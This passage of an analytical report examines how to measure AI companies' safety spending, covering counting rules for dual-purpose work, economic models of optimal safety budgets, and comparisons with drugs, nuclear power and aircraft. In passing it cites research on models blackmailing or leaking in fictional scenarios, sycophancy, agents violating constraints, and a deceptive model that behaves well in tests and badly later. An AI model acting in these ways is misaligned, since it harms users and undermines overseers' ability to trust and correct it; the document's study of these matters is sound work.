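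Wang and colleagues also found that models with more knowledge did better at retail customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). These samples are small, and an apparent trade-off between two of the safety benchmarks in seven models disappeared when they tested 18. Even so, the three benchmarks with the widest coverage ranked the same 18 models differently, so a developer could often find a benchmark that made it look safe. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) similarly finds that eight other safety tests do not measure a single property called safety.

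Whether larger models behave better or worse than smaller ones can change from one generation to the next. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that in Google's Gemini 2.5 family, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model, with average scores of 1.94 and 1.71 (higher is worse). In Gemini 3.0, the larger models did slightly better, at 1.46 against 1.53. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families in the same 40 scenarios. Misbehaviour became less common in five families and more common in four. The largest increase was about 23 percentage points, in xAI's Grok.

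Newer models are not automatically safer, which supports doing separate safety work. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) provides more direct support, reporting that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than general gains in capability would predict. But if work is classified as safety by its measured effect, the classification may have to change with every new generation of models. For example, work to reduce sycophancy would have looked like pure safety work on the evidence from Gemini 2.5, and a little less so after Gemini 3.0.

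Researchers also disagree about what a safety test should measure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that GPT-5 may count as less safe than the much weaker GPT-2 because it can help to design weapons and GPT-2 can't. If so, almost any work that makes a model more capable reduces safety in some way, including work that also makes it more honest. A dual-purpose project could then reduce safety overall even if the model's score improved on every safety benchmark.

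### The rules proposed in 2026

The compute disclosures proposed in 2026 include rules for classifying doubtful cases, so they can be made without waiting for better measurements. Most of the rules count such work as capability.

Dean and Larsen want companies to log every job run on their chips. Each entry would identify the person responsible and, for research jobs, the code and data. AI systems and human reviewers would then classify the jobs, counting any job with a positive effect on capability as capability work. The main examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training stronger models, and any internal use of AI that supports these. The company would also publish short descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that were not classified as capability work, so that outsiders could question the labels.

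The paper acknowledges that it has no crisp definition of capability work and that there are many edge cases. It treats this as tolerable as long as companies can't advance capability much through work classed as non-capability. In one place it defines capability as "any positive capabilities effects", but elsewhere it accepts research with "minimal" effects as non-capability. The stricter version would count work on human feedback, reliability and probably a good deal of interpretability as capability work.

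In another 2026 proposal, Westover and Sheffield also define "capabilities activities" broadly and prefer overcounting them to undercounting them. Anthropic's rule for work that serves safety and capabilities equally, which Soni reported, is less strict. It seems to allow a project that also improves the model to count as safety if it helps safety more. Anthropic's 6 percent figure depends on this rule.

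IFP, a think tank in Washington, proposes an approach that doesn't need a general line between safety and capability. It would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company passed a threshold, policy would encourage it to move resources either into spreading the use of existing AI or into making automated research safer, which includes work on society's resilience as well as on the models. A reliability project would raise concern only if it belonged to one of the specified kinds of research. Someone would still have to decide which activities are dangerous, but that may well be easier than deciding how much of a project counts as safety.

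The preference for overcounting capability makes sense for checking whether companies have slowed down. If a company could label capability research as safety, it could keep racing while reporting a slowdown, whereas labeling a safety project as capability only makes the company look faster than it is. But for judging how seriously a company takes risk, a rule that counts every doubtful project as capability will make a careful company look careless. Figures from these disclosures are therefore best treated as minimum estimates of safety work, even if the company applied its rule honestly.

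### How much the rule can matter

Suppose a company has 100 units of R&D, of which 5 are purely safety, 20 are dual-purpose and 75 are purely capability.

| Dual-purpose work counted as safety | Safety | Capability | Safety share of R&D | Safety-to-capability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 95 | 5% | 5.3% |
| Half | 15 | 85 | 15% | 17.6% |
| All | 25 | 75 | 25% | 33.3% |

The share varies by a factor of five and the ratio by a little more than six, although the company's work is the same in every row. For comparison, the different ways of dividing up the same compute disclosure changed the result by a factor of about three in the previous section.

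Real rules would fall between these rows. Suppose 8 of the 20 dual-purpose units help safety more than capability, 6 help both equally, and 6 help capability more. Dean and Larsen's rule, taken strictly, puts safety at 5 percent of R&D. A rule like Anthropic's would put it at 13 percent, if the rule counts work that is mainly protective as safety.

The choice of counting rule can also reverse a comparison between companies. Suppose a second company has 8 units of pure safety work, 2 of dual-purpose work and 90 of pure capability work. Its safety share of R&D is 8, 9 or 10 percent, depending on whether none, half or all of the dual-purpose work counts. It looks more careful than the first company if none counts, but less careful if half does. A ranking by safety share therefore partly reflects how companies organise their research, unless they all have about the same amount of dual-purpose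 work.

Splitting dual-purpose work evenly between safety and capability is arbitrary, even if it may look fair. Accountants face the same problem with joint products. A farmer who raises sheep for wool and meat can't say how much of the feed went into the wool. But the farmer could answer two narrower questions, and both have equivalents for an AI company.

If a company spends 5 units on work that only improves safety and 20 on dual-purpose work that also improves the product, its safety spending can be measured in two ways. The first is how much it would save if it stopped caring about safety, which is only 5 if it would do all the dual-purpose work anyway to improve the product. The second is how much it would have to spend to get the same safety benefits if it had no interest in the product, which could be as much as 25. The lower figure is better evidence of whether executives mean what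 they say about safety, because it leaves out what the company would have done for profit. The higher figure is a better guide to whether society is doing enough safety research, because it includes dual-purpose work that might reduce harm.

Even a range can support some conclusions. At most 25 percent of this company's R&D goes to safety, less than the third that Bengio and colleagues asked for, so the company misses their target however its work is labeled. A company could remove much of the doubt by reporting dual-purpose work separately, so that readers can apply whichever rule suits their question.

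### If safety is part of all engineering

Some people would reject any attempt to count safety work separately. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, sees safety and alignment as engineering problems like any other, according to *AI #188* by the blogger thezvi, who disagrees with much of what Huang says about AI. In the chip industry, a chip has to be safe and work every time, and nobody would think of dividing an engineer's day between making it work and making it safe. On this view, a count of separate safety projects understates what companies do, perhaps by a great deal. Anthropic relied on the same idea when it objected to the Glass.ai headcount on the grounds that safety is part of the work of all its key teams.

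This argument is strong for failures that customers notice. If an agent deletes files or invents figures in a report, the company loses business, so ordinary engineers will work on the problem whether or not anyone calls it safety. The argument is weaker for harm to people who aren't customers, and for failures that don't show up in normal use, such as a model that behaves well in tests and badly later. No product team would have needed Hubinger's deceptive model, for example. The argument is also convenient for companies, since one that did nothing beyond ordinary quality control could make it too.

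Environmental accounting has dealt with a similar problem for decades. A filter on a factory chimney is bought separately and only reduces pollution, so its cost is easy to count. If a factory instead switches to a process that produces less pollution and also uses less fuel, there is no obvious way to decide how much of the cost was environmental. Counting only add-on equipment would make the factory with the filter look greener, even if the one with the new process pollutes less. Classifiers are like the filter, while training that makes a model less inclined to cause harm is more like the new process.

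Economists have tried to estimate how much such accounts leave out. *Estimating the Hidden Costs of Environmental Regulation* (Joshi, Krishnan and Lave, 2001) used data from 55 American steel mills between 1979 and 1988 to compare the environmental costs identified in the mills' accounts with the mills' total costs, after allowing for other things that affect the cost of making steel. Each extra dollar of visible environmental cost was associated with a rise of 10 to 11 dollars in total cost, so 9 to 10 dollars were hidden in other accounts. This is a marginal estimate, so it does not mean that the mills' entire environmental costs were ten times what they reported.

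Other industries may differ. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2001), in *The Cost of Environmental Protection*, studied a wider group of American manufacturers and estimated that an extra dollar of reported environmental spending raised total costs by about 82 cents, though with a large margin of error. A figure below a dollar would mean that environmental spending brought some savings elsewhere, for example through a cleaner process that burns less fuel. The two studies suggest that reported spending can be a poor guide to true cost, but they don't agree on whether it understates or overstates that cost.

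Safety budgets in AI could also understate or overstate what safety costs a company. If a company delays a release by a month for extra tests, it may lose a lot of revenue, but the loss won't appear in its safety budget. If it trains a model to check its own work, it may record the cost as safety spending and then recover it from customers who want a more reliable product. Finding out which effect is larger would require something like the steel study, with comparable cost data from many companies over many years, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models.

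## How much a careful firm would spend

Even if everyone agreed on which work counts as safety and companies published exact figures for it, a low safety share would show a lack of concern only if a more concerned firm in the same position would have spent more. Premise 2 assumes this, but we can test it with a simple model.

### A model of one firm

Suppose a firm might have one serious accident, which would cause a loss of *L* million dollars and has probability *p* if the firm spends nothing on safety. Spending *s* million dollars on safety lowers the probability to *p* · e^(−*ks*), so each extra million removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. The constant *k* is the productivity of safety spending. If *k* is 0.05 per million, that fraction is about 5 percent. The firm gives the loss a weight *w*, which is 1 if it treats a dollar of loss like a dollar of its own money and 0.5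 if it counts only half the loss.

The firm chooses *s* to make the following sum as small as possible:

*s* + *wpL* · e^(−*ks*)

The first term is the money it spends, and the second is the expected loss that remains, as the firm sees it. One more dollar of spending adds a dollar to the first term and takes *kwpL* · e^(−*ks*) dollars off the second. The firm should keep spending until the second amount has fallen to a dollar. Solving for *s* gives

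*s* = ln(*kwpL*) / *k*

where ln is the natural logarithm. If *kwpL* is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves no more than a dollar, so the firm spends nothing.

Now suppose the starting probability is 10 percent and the loss is $1 billion, so the expected loss is $100 million. The firm's research budget is $200 million.

| Weight on the loss (*w*) | Productivity (*k*, per million) | Best spending | Share of research budget | Accident probability that remains |
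|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | $0 | 0% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.012 | $15 million | 8% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 0.05 | $32 million | 16% | 2% |
| 1 | 0.5 | $8 million | 4% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | $18 million | 9% | 4% |

The first four firms care equally about the accident, yet their safety shares range from zero to 16 percent. Spending rises and then falls as safety work becomes more productive. The least productive work reduces risk too little to be worth buying, while a few million dollars of the most productive work removes nearly all the risk, leaving the firm little reason to spend more.

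The firm in the last row counts only half the loss but spends more than twice as much as the fully concerned firm with *k* = 0.5, so ranking the two by safety share would put the less concerned firm first. Ranking firms by remaining risk can fail too, because the half-concerned firm ends up with a lower accident probability than the fully concerned firm with *k* = 0.012.

Premise 2 does hold when everything else is equal. Of the two firms with *k* = 0.05, the more concerned one spends $32 million and the other $18 million. The premise is therefore most reliable for comparing firms that build similar products with similar methods, or one firm with itself over a short period. It is much less reliable for comparing a company that faces a well-understood hazard with one whose researchers don't yet know what would help.

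The formula doesn't include the research budget, so doubling that budget would halve the firm's best safety share if its risks stayed the same. But a bigger research programme may create bigger risks, which would raise the best amount of safety spending.

### What would reveal the firm's concern

An outsider can't work out *w* from a ratio alone, but could do so from the remaining risk, the size of the loss and the productivity of further spending. In the model, at a firm's best level of spending, the next million dollars would prevent 1/*w* million dollars of expected loss, which is $1 million for a fully concerned firm and $2 million for the half-concerned firm.

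A list of the safety projects the firm turned down would be a more practical source. If the firm refused to pay $1 million for a project that would have prevented $4 million of expected loss, it gives that loss a weight of less than a quarter. Such estimates would be rough, especially for accidents that have never happened, but they would at least measure the right quantity, which is the weight the firm gives to losses.

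High spending is more informative than low spending. Whatever the value of *k*, the best amount to spend is never more than *wpL* divided by e, or about 37 percent of the expected loss as the firm weighs it. In the example, a half-concerned firm would never spend more than about $18 million. A firm that spends $32 million must therefore have a weight of at least 0.87, provided that outsiders are right about *p* and *L* and that the firm bought the work to improve safety. Low spending is harder to interpret, since it could mean low concern, low risk, or safety work that is either very effective or nearly useless.

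Uncertainty about whether safety research works doesn't by itself justify a tiny budget. Suppose a fully concerned firm thinks *k* is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.05. It would spend nothing if it knew *k* was 0.01, and $32 million if it knew *k* was 0.05. Because it doesn't know, it should spend about $28 million, since the possible benefit is large compared with the possible waste. It should also be willing to fund small experiments to find out which value is right.

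### The 37 percent ceiling in computer security

A well-known model of the same kind comes from computer security. Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002) considers a firm protecting one set of information, such as a customer list. The firm's expected loss if it spends nothing more is the chance of an attack, times the chance that the attack succeeds, times the loss it would cause. For two broad families of formulas linking spending to risk, the paper proves that the firm should never spend more than 1/e of that expected loss, the same 37 percent as above, and often should spend much less. In a simple version of one family, the maximum is 25 percent.

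Greater danger doesn't always justify greater spending either. In the second of their two families, protection becomes very expensive when an attack is almost certain to succeed. In one of their examples, with $400,000 at stake, the firm should spend nothing if an attack's chance of success is below about 10 percent or above about 70 percent. They illustrate the high end with news that a company wants to sell a division, which can leak through so many people that modest precautions hardly help.

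Some people think that no affordable research could make a very capable AI system safe. They could accept Gordon and Loeb's reasoning and still regard a small safety budget as damning, because an AI company can decide not to build the system. The firm in Gordon and Loeb's model already has the information it needs to protect.

Several assumptions support the 37 percent ceiling:

- The firm makes one decision at one moment, about one set of information.
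- It is risk-neutral, which means that it minds a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million exactly as much as a certain loss of $1 million.
- The first dollar of extra protection already does some good, and each further dollar does less.
- Extra protection has no fixed cost.
- The loss is not catastrophic.

Without the fourth assumption, a careful firm might spend much more. Suppose that a single piece of equipment costs $90 million and would remove an expected loss of $100 million, and that nothing cheaper would help. A careful firm would buy it, spending 90 percent of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb accept that fixed costs can push spending above their ceiling, and they leave open whether the ceiling holds for every formula that meets their other conditions.

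The ceiling isn't meant to cover catastrophes, because it assumes risk neutrality, which is unrealistic when a loss is immense. Most people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid ruin, which is why they buy insurance. So the ceiling is a reasonable guide for a company that wants to protect its customer list, but not for one that thinks its product might kill a large part of humanity.

The ceiling is also a percentage of the expected loss, not of any budget. Its closeness to the third of AI R&D budgets that Bengio and colleagues proposed is a coincidence. A firm with an expected loss of $10 million and a research budget of $2 billion would reach the ceiling by spending less than 0.2 percent of that budget on safety.

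### Harm that falls on other people

The weight *w* combines the share of the loss that would fall on the firm itself with how much the firm cares about the rest, which is the external harm. Suppose the firm would bear only a fifth of the $1,000 million loss and doesn't care about anyone else's losses. Then *w* is 0.2 and, with *k* = 0.05, the best decision for the firm is to spend nothing. If it counted everyone's losses, it would spend $32 million.

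Now suppose a new law makes the firm pay for all the damage it causes. It will spend the full $32 million, although its managers care no more about other people than before. So even an exact measurement of *w* would show how the firm behaves under its current laws and contracts, which is not quite the same as its attitude.

Liability can't fully correct a firm's incentive to spend too little on preventing the largest risks. A firm can't pay out more than it is worth, and after a global catastrophe there might be no court left to hear the case. That incentive is therefore likely to be strongest for the dangers that worry people most.

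Contracts between companies can have a similar effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider sells access to its language model to several competing firms. The firms could be, for example, travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies lose money and reputation from such mistakes but the provider doesn't, so it benefits from a safer model only because it can charge the agencies more for access.

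The provider has to bargain over that charge, so it gets only part of the benefit it creates. Suppose $10 million of extra safety training would save each of five agencies $4 million, or $20 million in total. If bargaining would give the provider 40 percent of the savings, it would earn $8 million, which is less than the training costs. It therefore does not do the training, although the provider and agencies together would be $10 million better off if it did. In Tsoy's model, the provider may invest less than would be best for the industry's total profit, and less than would be best when the benefit to consumers from prices and products is also counted.

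The agencies, by contrast, generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take business from its rivals. The provider and the agencies in the model all have the same motive, profit, so differences between their safety budgets reflect their places in the supply chain rather than how seriously they take risk.

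Tsoy's model covers fairly minor errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophic risk. The provider's incentive to prevent catastrophes could well be weaker still. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that embarrasses it less often, but it has little reason to pay extra to make the same model less likely to help a stranger make a weapon.

### What a whole society would pay

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones avoids the problem of external harm by asking what a society should spend when it counts the lives of everyone in it. He begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent and led the United States to give up about 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP). Many experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe in the next decade is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might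 be worthwhile.

Jones admits that the comparison has many limits and that no one has shown 4 percent to be the right amount for Covid. The cost also consisted of economic activity that people gave up, and it was fairly clear how staying at home would reduce infections. It is much less clear what governments would achieve by spending the same sum on AI safety.

The main argument starts from the value of a life, which US agencies commonly put at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than US GDP per person of about $85,000 a year. If the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, the country could spread the cost by spending 5 to 10 percent of its income each year. That would be worthwhile only if the money removed the whole risk, so Jones then adjusts for how well the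 spending works.

The formula has the same exponential shape as the single-firm model. The main case assumes that AI has a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction within a decade, and that no amount of money can remove more than half of that risk. It also assumes that spending is fairly ineffective. In slides from August 2025, Jones explains that spending a whole year's GDP would lower the risk only from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

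Since nobody knows the right numbers, Jones ran the calculation 10 million times. Each run drew the extinction risk from a range of 0 to 2 percent, and the effectiveness of spending, the value of a life and the time available from ranges of their own. The best amount to spend was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs, and averaged 8.1 percent. These figures give no weight to future generations. If people also cared about a future population as large as today's, the best amount in the main case would rise from 15.8 to 29.5 percent.

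The Stanford Graduate School of Business puts 1 percent of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. That is about half of what analysts expected companies to invest in AI in the United States in 2026, and far more than anyone spends on AI safety.

In 33 percent of the runs, however, the best amount was zero, because the risk was very small or spending could do little about it. For example, spending in the main case would drop to zero if the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, or if money were one-fifth as effective. As in the model of a single firm, the best amount rises with effectiveness and then falls. If spending a year's GDP could remove 20 percent of the avoidable risk, the best amount would be 7.2 percent of GDP. At 50 percent it would be 15.8 percent, and at 80 percent it would fall back to 12.5 percent.

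The 65 percent is a share of the combinations of numbers Jones chose to try, not the probability that society should spend this much. Nobody has data on how much extinction risk a billion dollars removes. Still, the stakes are so high that spending almost nothing is right only if the risk is tiny or the money would barely reduce it. This is a good argument that society as a whole spends too little, and Jones thinks about $100 billion a year, a third of 1 percent of GDP, is "straightforward to justify".

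This is a weaker argument about AI companies' attitudes, because no single lab could pay such sums or would receive most of the benefit. Jones says that the labs' actions have huge effects on others and that the result is almost certainly inefficient without some intervention. One possible remedy is a tax on AI chips to fund safety research.

### More safety compute in one scenario

Gan models a single lab and its compute, so the numbers come closer to the ratios companies publish. The lab goes from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. Safety research during this time builds up knowledge that reduces every later risk. If the lab goes at full speed and uses 5 percent of its compute for safety, the modeled probability that humans permanently lose control of AI is 75 percent.

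Gan then lets safety research take compute from customers while capability research keeps its 50 percent.

| Safety share of all compute | Customers' share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 75% |
| 15% | 35% | 58% |
| about 31% | about 19% | 41% |
| about 46% | about 4% | 31% |

The first 10 percentage points added to the safety share lower the probability by 17 points, and the last 15 lower it by only 10. None of these shares is right in general. Gan limits how much service customers may lose and then looks for the allocation that reduces risk the most, so the 15 percent in the second row (14.77 percent before rounding) depends on that limit. If the starting probability is 25 percent instead of 75, a 15 percent share lowers it to 16 percent.

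These probabilities depend heavily on judgements that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One is the productivity of safety research, which Gan sets so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. If the pause would cut it only to 50 percent, a safety share of 15 percent leaves a 63 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 58 percent. Gan also assumes that half of the lab's usual safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half has diminishing returns, so roughly tripling the safety share speeds up learning by only about 36 percent.

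The model also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. When Gan lets the danger continue, a plan with the same limit on lost services leaves a 99 percent probability of catastrophe. The model has only one lab, which a regulator can observe and control, and a fixed deadline in place of rivals. Gan describes the results as consequences of one scenario, not as estimates. No one can use them to estimate how much safer a real lab would be if it tripled its safety share, but they show two ways a share can mislead even when safety research works as well as Gan supposes.

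The first is timing. If the lab may vary its shares over time, the best plan for the same loss of customer service starts with more than a third of compute on safety and reduces that share in steps to 5 percent. This plan lowers the probability of catastrophe to 51 percent, compared with 58 percent for the constant share, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later. Anyone who measured this lab only in its last few months would find a safety share of 5 percent, the same share as the reckless lab in the first row.

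The second is the speed of capability research. In another of Gan's plans, safety gets 14.3 percent of compute, slightly less than in the second row of the table. Customers still get 45 percent, and capability research falls to 40.7 percent. The probability of catastrophe is 55 percent, lower than in the second row despite the smaller safety share, because slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous stages. The safety-to-capability ratio reflects the risk better than the safety share does here, since it is higher under the safer plan, at 35 percent compared with 30 percent.

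### When the amount matters and when the share does

In Gan's main calculation, how fast the lab learns about safety depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount. The lab's compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share provides twice as much compute after half a year, yet the lab learns no faster. This assumption could be right if larger models need proportionally larger experiments. It is less convincing for ideas that work on a model of any size. Gan also calculates a version in which compute growth speeds up learning.

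The firm in the earlier example spent $32 million of its $200 million research budget on safety. A second hypothetical firm is ten times as large, with a research budget of $2 billion. An accident would cost it $10 billion, and the starting probability of one is still 10 percent. How much it should spend on safety depends on the kind of safety work it needs.

If safety work produces knowledge that the firm can reuse everywhere, such as a better training method, a million dollars removes the same fraction of the risk in a large firm as in a small one. Productivity stays at 0.05 per million, and the best amount for the large firm to spend is $78 million. That is more than twice what the small firm spends, but only 4 percent of the research budget instead of 16 percent. The large firm is also safer, with an accident probability of 0.2 percent instead of 2 percent.

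If the work consists of checking what the product does, ten times as much use requires ten times as much checking. A million dollars then removes a tenth as much of the risk, so productivity falls to 0.005 per million. The best amount is $322 million, which is 16 percent of the budget, as in the small firm. For this kind of work, a falling share is a bad sign because the firm is checking a smaller part of what its product does.

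Monitoring can use a lot of compute. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes Safety Reasoner, a model that checks other models' outputs and blocks any that are unsafe. In some launches, this kind of safety reasoning used as much as 16 percent of total compute. That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 6 percent, which covers only research. Testing falls between monitoring and reusable knowledge, since a company must repeat many tests for each new model but not for each new customer.

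Knowledge can also spread between firms. If ten firms of the original size pooled everything they learned about safety, together they should spend the same $78 million as the single large firm, or about $8 million each. Each would have a safety share of only 4 percent but would be much safer than a firm that spent 16 percent on its own. In this case the industry's total spending matters far more than any one firm's share.

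But each firm would also be tempted to wait for the others to spend. If every firm counts only its own losses, the group stops spending at a total of $32 million, because beyond that point another million would save each firm less than a million. The average share would be less than 2 percent, and each firm's accident probability would be ten times as high as if they had cooperated. If safety shares were low across the industry, an observer could tell from total spending, but not from the shares alone, whether the firms were pooling their research or leaving it to one another.

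## Comparing one industry with another

Critics of AI companies often point to industries that seem to take more care. The Mint column compared AI with nuclear energy, aviation and pharmaceuticals. Fortune (2023) reported that Stuart Russell asked a festival audience whether they would board an untested plane, and told them that governments regulate even sandwiches much more than AI. Russell's comparison of regulation is fair, but comparing spending would require knowing what share of their budgets the three industries devote to safety. There seems to be no published figure for any of them comparable to Anthropic's 6 percent of research compute or Glass.ai's 3 percent of staff.

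Researchers who draw lessons from these industries mostly study their practices. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work that borrows from nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance to design risk management, liability rules and accident reporting for AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists tools such as audits, backup defences, safety margins and the principle of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable". A company could adopt all of these without anyone knowing what share of its budget they take.

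### Medicines

A new drug usually goes through three phases of trials on people before a regulator approves it. In phase 1, a few dozen volunteers take it, mainly so researchers can find a safe dose. In phase 2, perhaps a few hundred patients take it, and doctors look for both side effects and signs that it works. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The same patients, doctors and blood tests are used to find out whether the drug helps and whether it harms, so there is no separate cost for safety.

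Doctors also can't judge whether a drug is safe enough without knowing how well it works. They accept side effects from a cancer drug that they would not accept from a headache pill. Even a drug with no side effects can be dangerous if it doesn't work, because a patient may die from taking it instead of an effective one.

Suppose that developing a drug costs 100 units: 30 for discovery, 5 for animal toxicity tests, 10 for phase 1, 15 for phase 2 and 40 for phase 3. The safety share is 15 percent if only the animal tests and phase 1 count as safety spending, 42.5 percent if half of the spending on phases 2 and 3 also counts, and 70 percent if all the testing counts. When work serves safety and capability equally, Anthropic counts it as capability work. A similar rule for drugs would give a safety share of about 15 percent, so if a critic compared the 70 percent with Anthropic's 6 percent,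 the gap would mostly reflect different counting rules.

Testing is also much more expensive in medicine. An AI company can ask a model thousands of questions in an afternoon, while a drug company may have to follow thousands of patients for years. The drug company would therefore have a higher safety share even if its managers cared no more about harm. A critic could reply that AI tests are cheap because they are shallow, and that developers should run long trials with real users before a full release. The critic may well be right, but would have to show it by examining the tests.

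### Nuclear power

Nuclear power at least has a careful study of its costs. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined why American plants became so expensive. Across 107 plants, construction costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. It also broke down the cost of one common design into 61 accounts and found that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, caused 72 percent of the increase between 1976 and 1987.

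They estimated the effect of safety requirements on cost for only one component, the containment building, which is the airtight steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. They modelled its cost from the amounts and prices of steel and concrete, workers' wages and how fast crews installed the materials, then traced changes in these to broader causes. The cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Roughly 30 percent of the increase came from inspectors and other safety staff on site, whose checks slowed the work. About another 30 percent came from R&D, including new designs, and the remaining 40 percent or so came from problems such as poor morale and badly organised sites.

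The 30 percent figure is a share of the increase in one building's cost, not of the total cost of nuclear power. The building's direct cost was 3 to 4 percent of the whole plant's in 1976 and 1987. If the building's cost had doubled, the on-site safety checks would account for 15 percent of its final cost. If the building still made up 4 percent of the plant's cost, that would be 0.6 percent of the plant's cost.

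But treating 0.6 percent as safety's share would be just as misleading, because it leaves out the building, which exists mainly for safety. It also leaves out the new design. Westinghouse, the manufacturer, separated the steel shell from the concrete around it so that air could cool the reactor naturally in an emergency, without relying on operators. The separate shell had to be about five times as thick, and the extra thickness was the largest source of higher costs after 1987. This was surely safety work in part, but Eash-Gates and colleagues put it under R&D because the designers also wanted a plant that was simpler and easier to build. They warn that such work has several aims and that nobody can strictly divide it into safety and everything else.

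People disagree about how much of the wider cost increase safety rules caused. IFP cites the 72 percent figure for indirect costs and adds that, according to most observers, growing regulation made plants harder to build. MIT News, in its summary of the research, calls safety regulation just one of numerous factors. Regulation probably did cause a good part of the indirect costs, since the government database behind the study attributes repeated redesign and rework to new rules. But the 72 percent covers indirect costs from every cause. Missing materials and tools, which have little to do with safety, accounted for 27 percent of unproductive time in a survey of workers at six plants.

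Some of the money spent because of safety rules may not have made plants safer. If a crew waits two days for an inspector, the plant costs more but is no safer than if the inspector had come at once. A country with slow inspectors could therefore report a higher safety share for the same reactor. Also, all these figures cover the cost of building plants, whereas the published AI shares cover research or staff. The closest AI equivalent to building a power plant is probably building a data centre.

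### Aircraft

In aircraft, most of the cost of safety is part of the design. The *International AI Safety Report* describes safety engineering as making sure that a critical system, such as flight control, works as intended even when some of its parts fail. One method is redundancy, which means fitting more parts than the aircraft needs when everything works. If a flight computer fails once in 10,000 flights, and failures are independent, two computers will both fail on the same flight once in 100 million flights, and three will all fail once in a trillion.

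Much of the expense comes from making the computers independent of one another. Three identical computers with the same software fault can fail together, so engineers may have to write different software, run the wiring along separate routes and work out what happens when two computers disagree. The price of the spare computers is easy to find, but the extra hours are harder to count because they are spread across everyone who designed the system.

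Some redundancy also makes the aircraft more useful. An airliner with two engines must be able to keep climbing if one fails during take-off, so each engine is more powerful than normal flight requires. The extra power also helps the aircraft carry more or use a shorter runway. To calculate how much of the engines' cost counts as safety spending, an accountant would need to know which engines the manufacturer would have chosen if it had ignored safety, but manufacturers don't produce such a design for comparison.

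Certification spending is also hard to divide between safety and capability. An aircraft manufacturer must use calculations, ground tests and test flights to show a regulator that its design meets detailed standards. A test flight that shows how the aircraft handles near its limits may also show how much fuel it burns. If Glass.ai counted job titles at the manufacturer, it would probably find that only a small minority included the word "safety". Yet the engineers who decide how thick to make a wing have more influence on whether passengers survive than the people with those titles.

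### Spending that the law requires

Suppose someone solved these accounting problems and found that drug companies spend 40 percent of their development budgets on safety and an AI company spends 6 percent. The law requires most of the drug companies' tests. If the law makes a company spend 40 percent, an outsider sees 40 whether its managers would have chosen 10 or 35. Only spending above the legal minimum shows what the managers want, and the minimum shows how seriously the regulator takes the risk.

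American AI companies have had much more freedom. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that no AI company is legally required to listen to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests the most advanced models. According to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*, the White House's 2026 framework for testing models before release is also "voluntary" and exempts models that anyone can download. A dollar an AI company spends on safety is therefore better evidence of its attitude than a dollar a drug company spends on a compulsory trial. The 6 percent could reflect more concern than the 40 percent.

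AI companies' safety spending isn't purely voluntary, however. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. Transformer reports that in 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models and delayed one of OpenAI's before approving it. A company that fears similar restrictions or delays has a commercial reason to pay for more tests, even if no law specifies them.

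Companies also influence what the law requires. Russell blamed the lack of AI rules partly on technology companies, which he said had spent decades telling governments that regulation stifles innovation. If he is right, a low legal minimum reflects the companies' attitude as well as the regulator's. Outsiders could learn more about a company's attitude from its lobbying than from its safety share.

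### Young and mature industries

A mature industry did much of its safety research in the past. A new aircraft manufacturer doesn't need to rediscover metal fatigue, because the lessons of earlier crashes are in the textbooks and certification rules. It benefits from that research, but none of the cost appears in its accounts.

Suppose an industry spent 20 percent of its research budget on safety for its first 30 years and now spends 5 percent. An AI company that spends 6 percent today would look slightly more careful than the industry is now, but much less careful than the industry was at the same age. The fair comparison for AI would be with aviation or nuclear power in their early decades, but safety shares from that period would be even harder to reconstruct than current ones.

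Safety doesn't always get cheaper as an industry matures. About 80 percent of the rise in the cost of nuclear containment buildings between 1976 and 2017 came after 1987, when the industry had decades of experience. Accidents can also change what an industry thinks it needs. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the speed at which American crews installed steel and concrete in nuclear plants dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980, partly because of new rules on documentation and inspection.

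Safety findings may also go out of date faster in AI than in older industries. Metal fatigue works the same way in every new aircraft, but the behaviour of AI models can change from one generation to the next. AI companies may therefore have to keep paying for safety research that a mature industry could stop funding.

### Averages across firms

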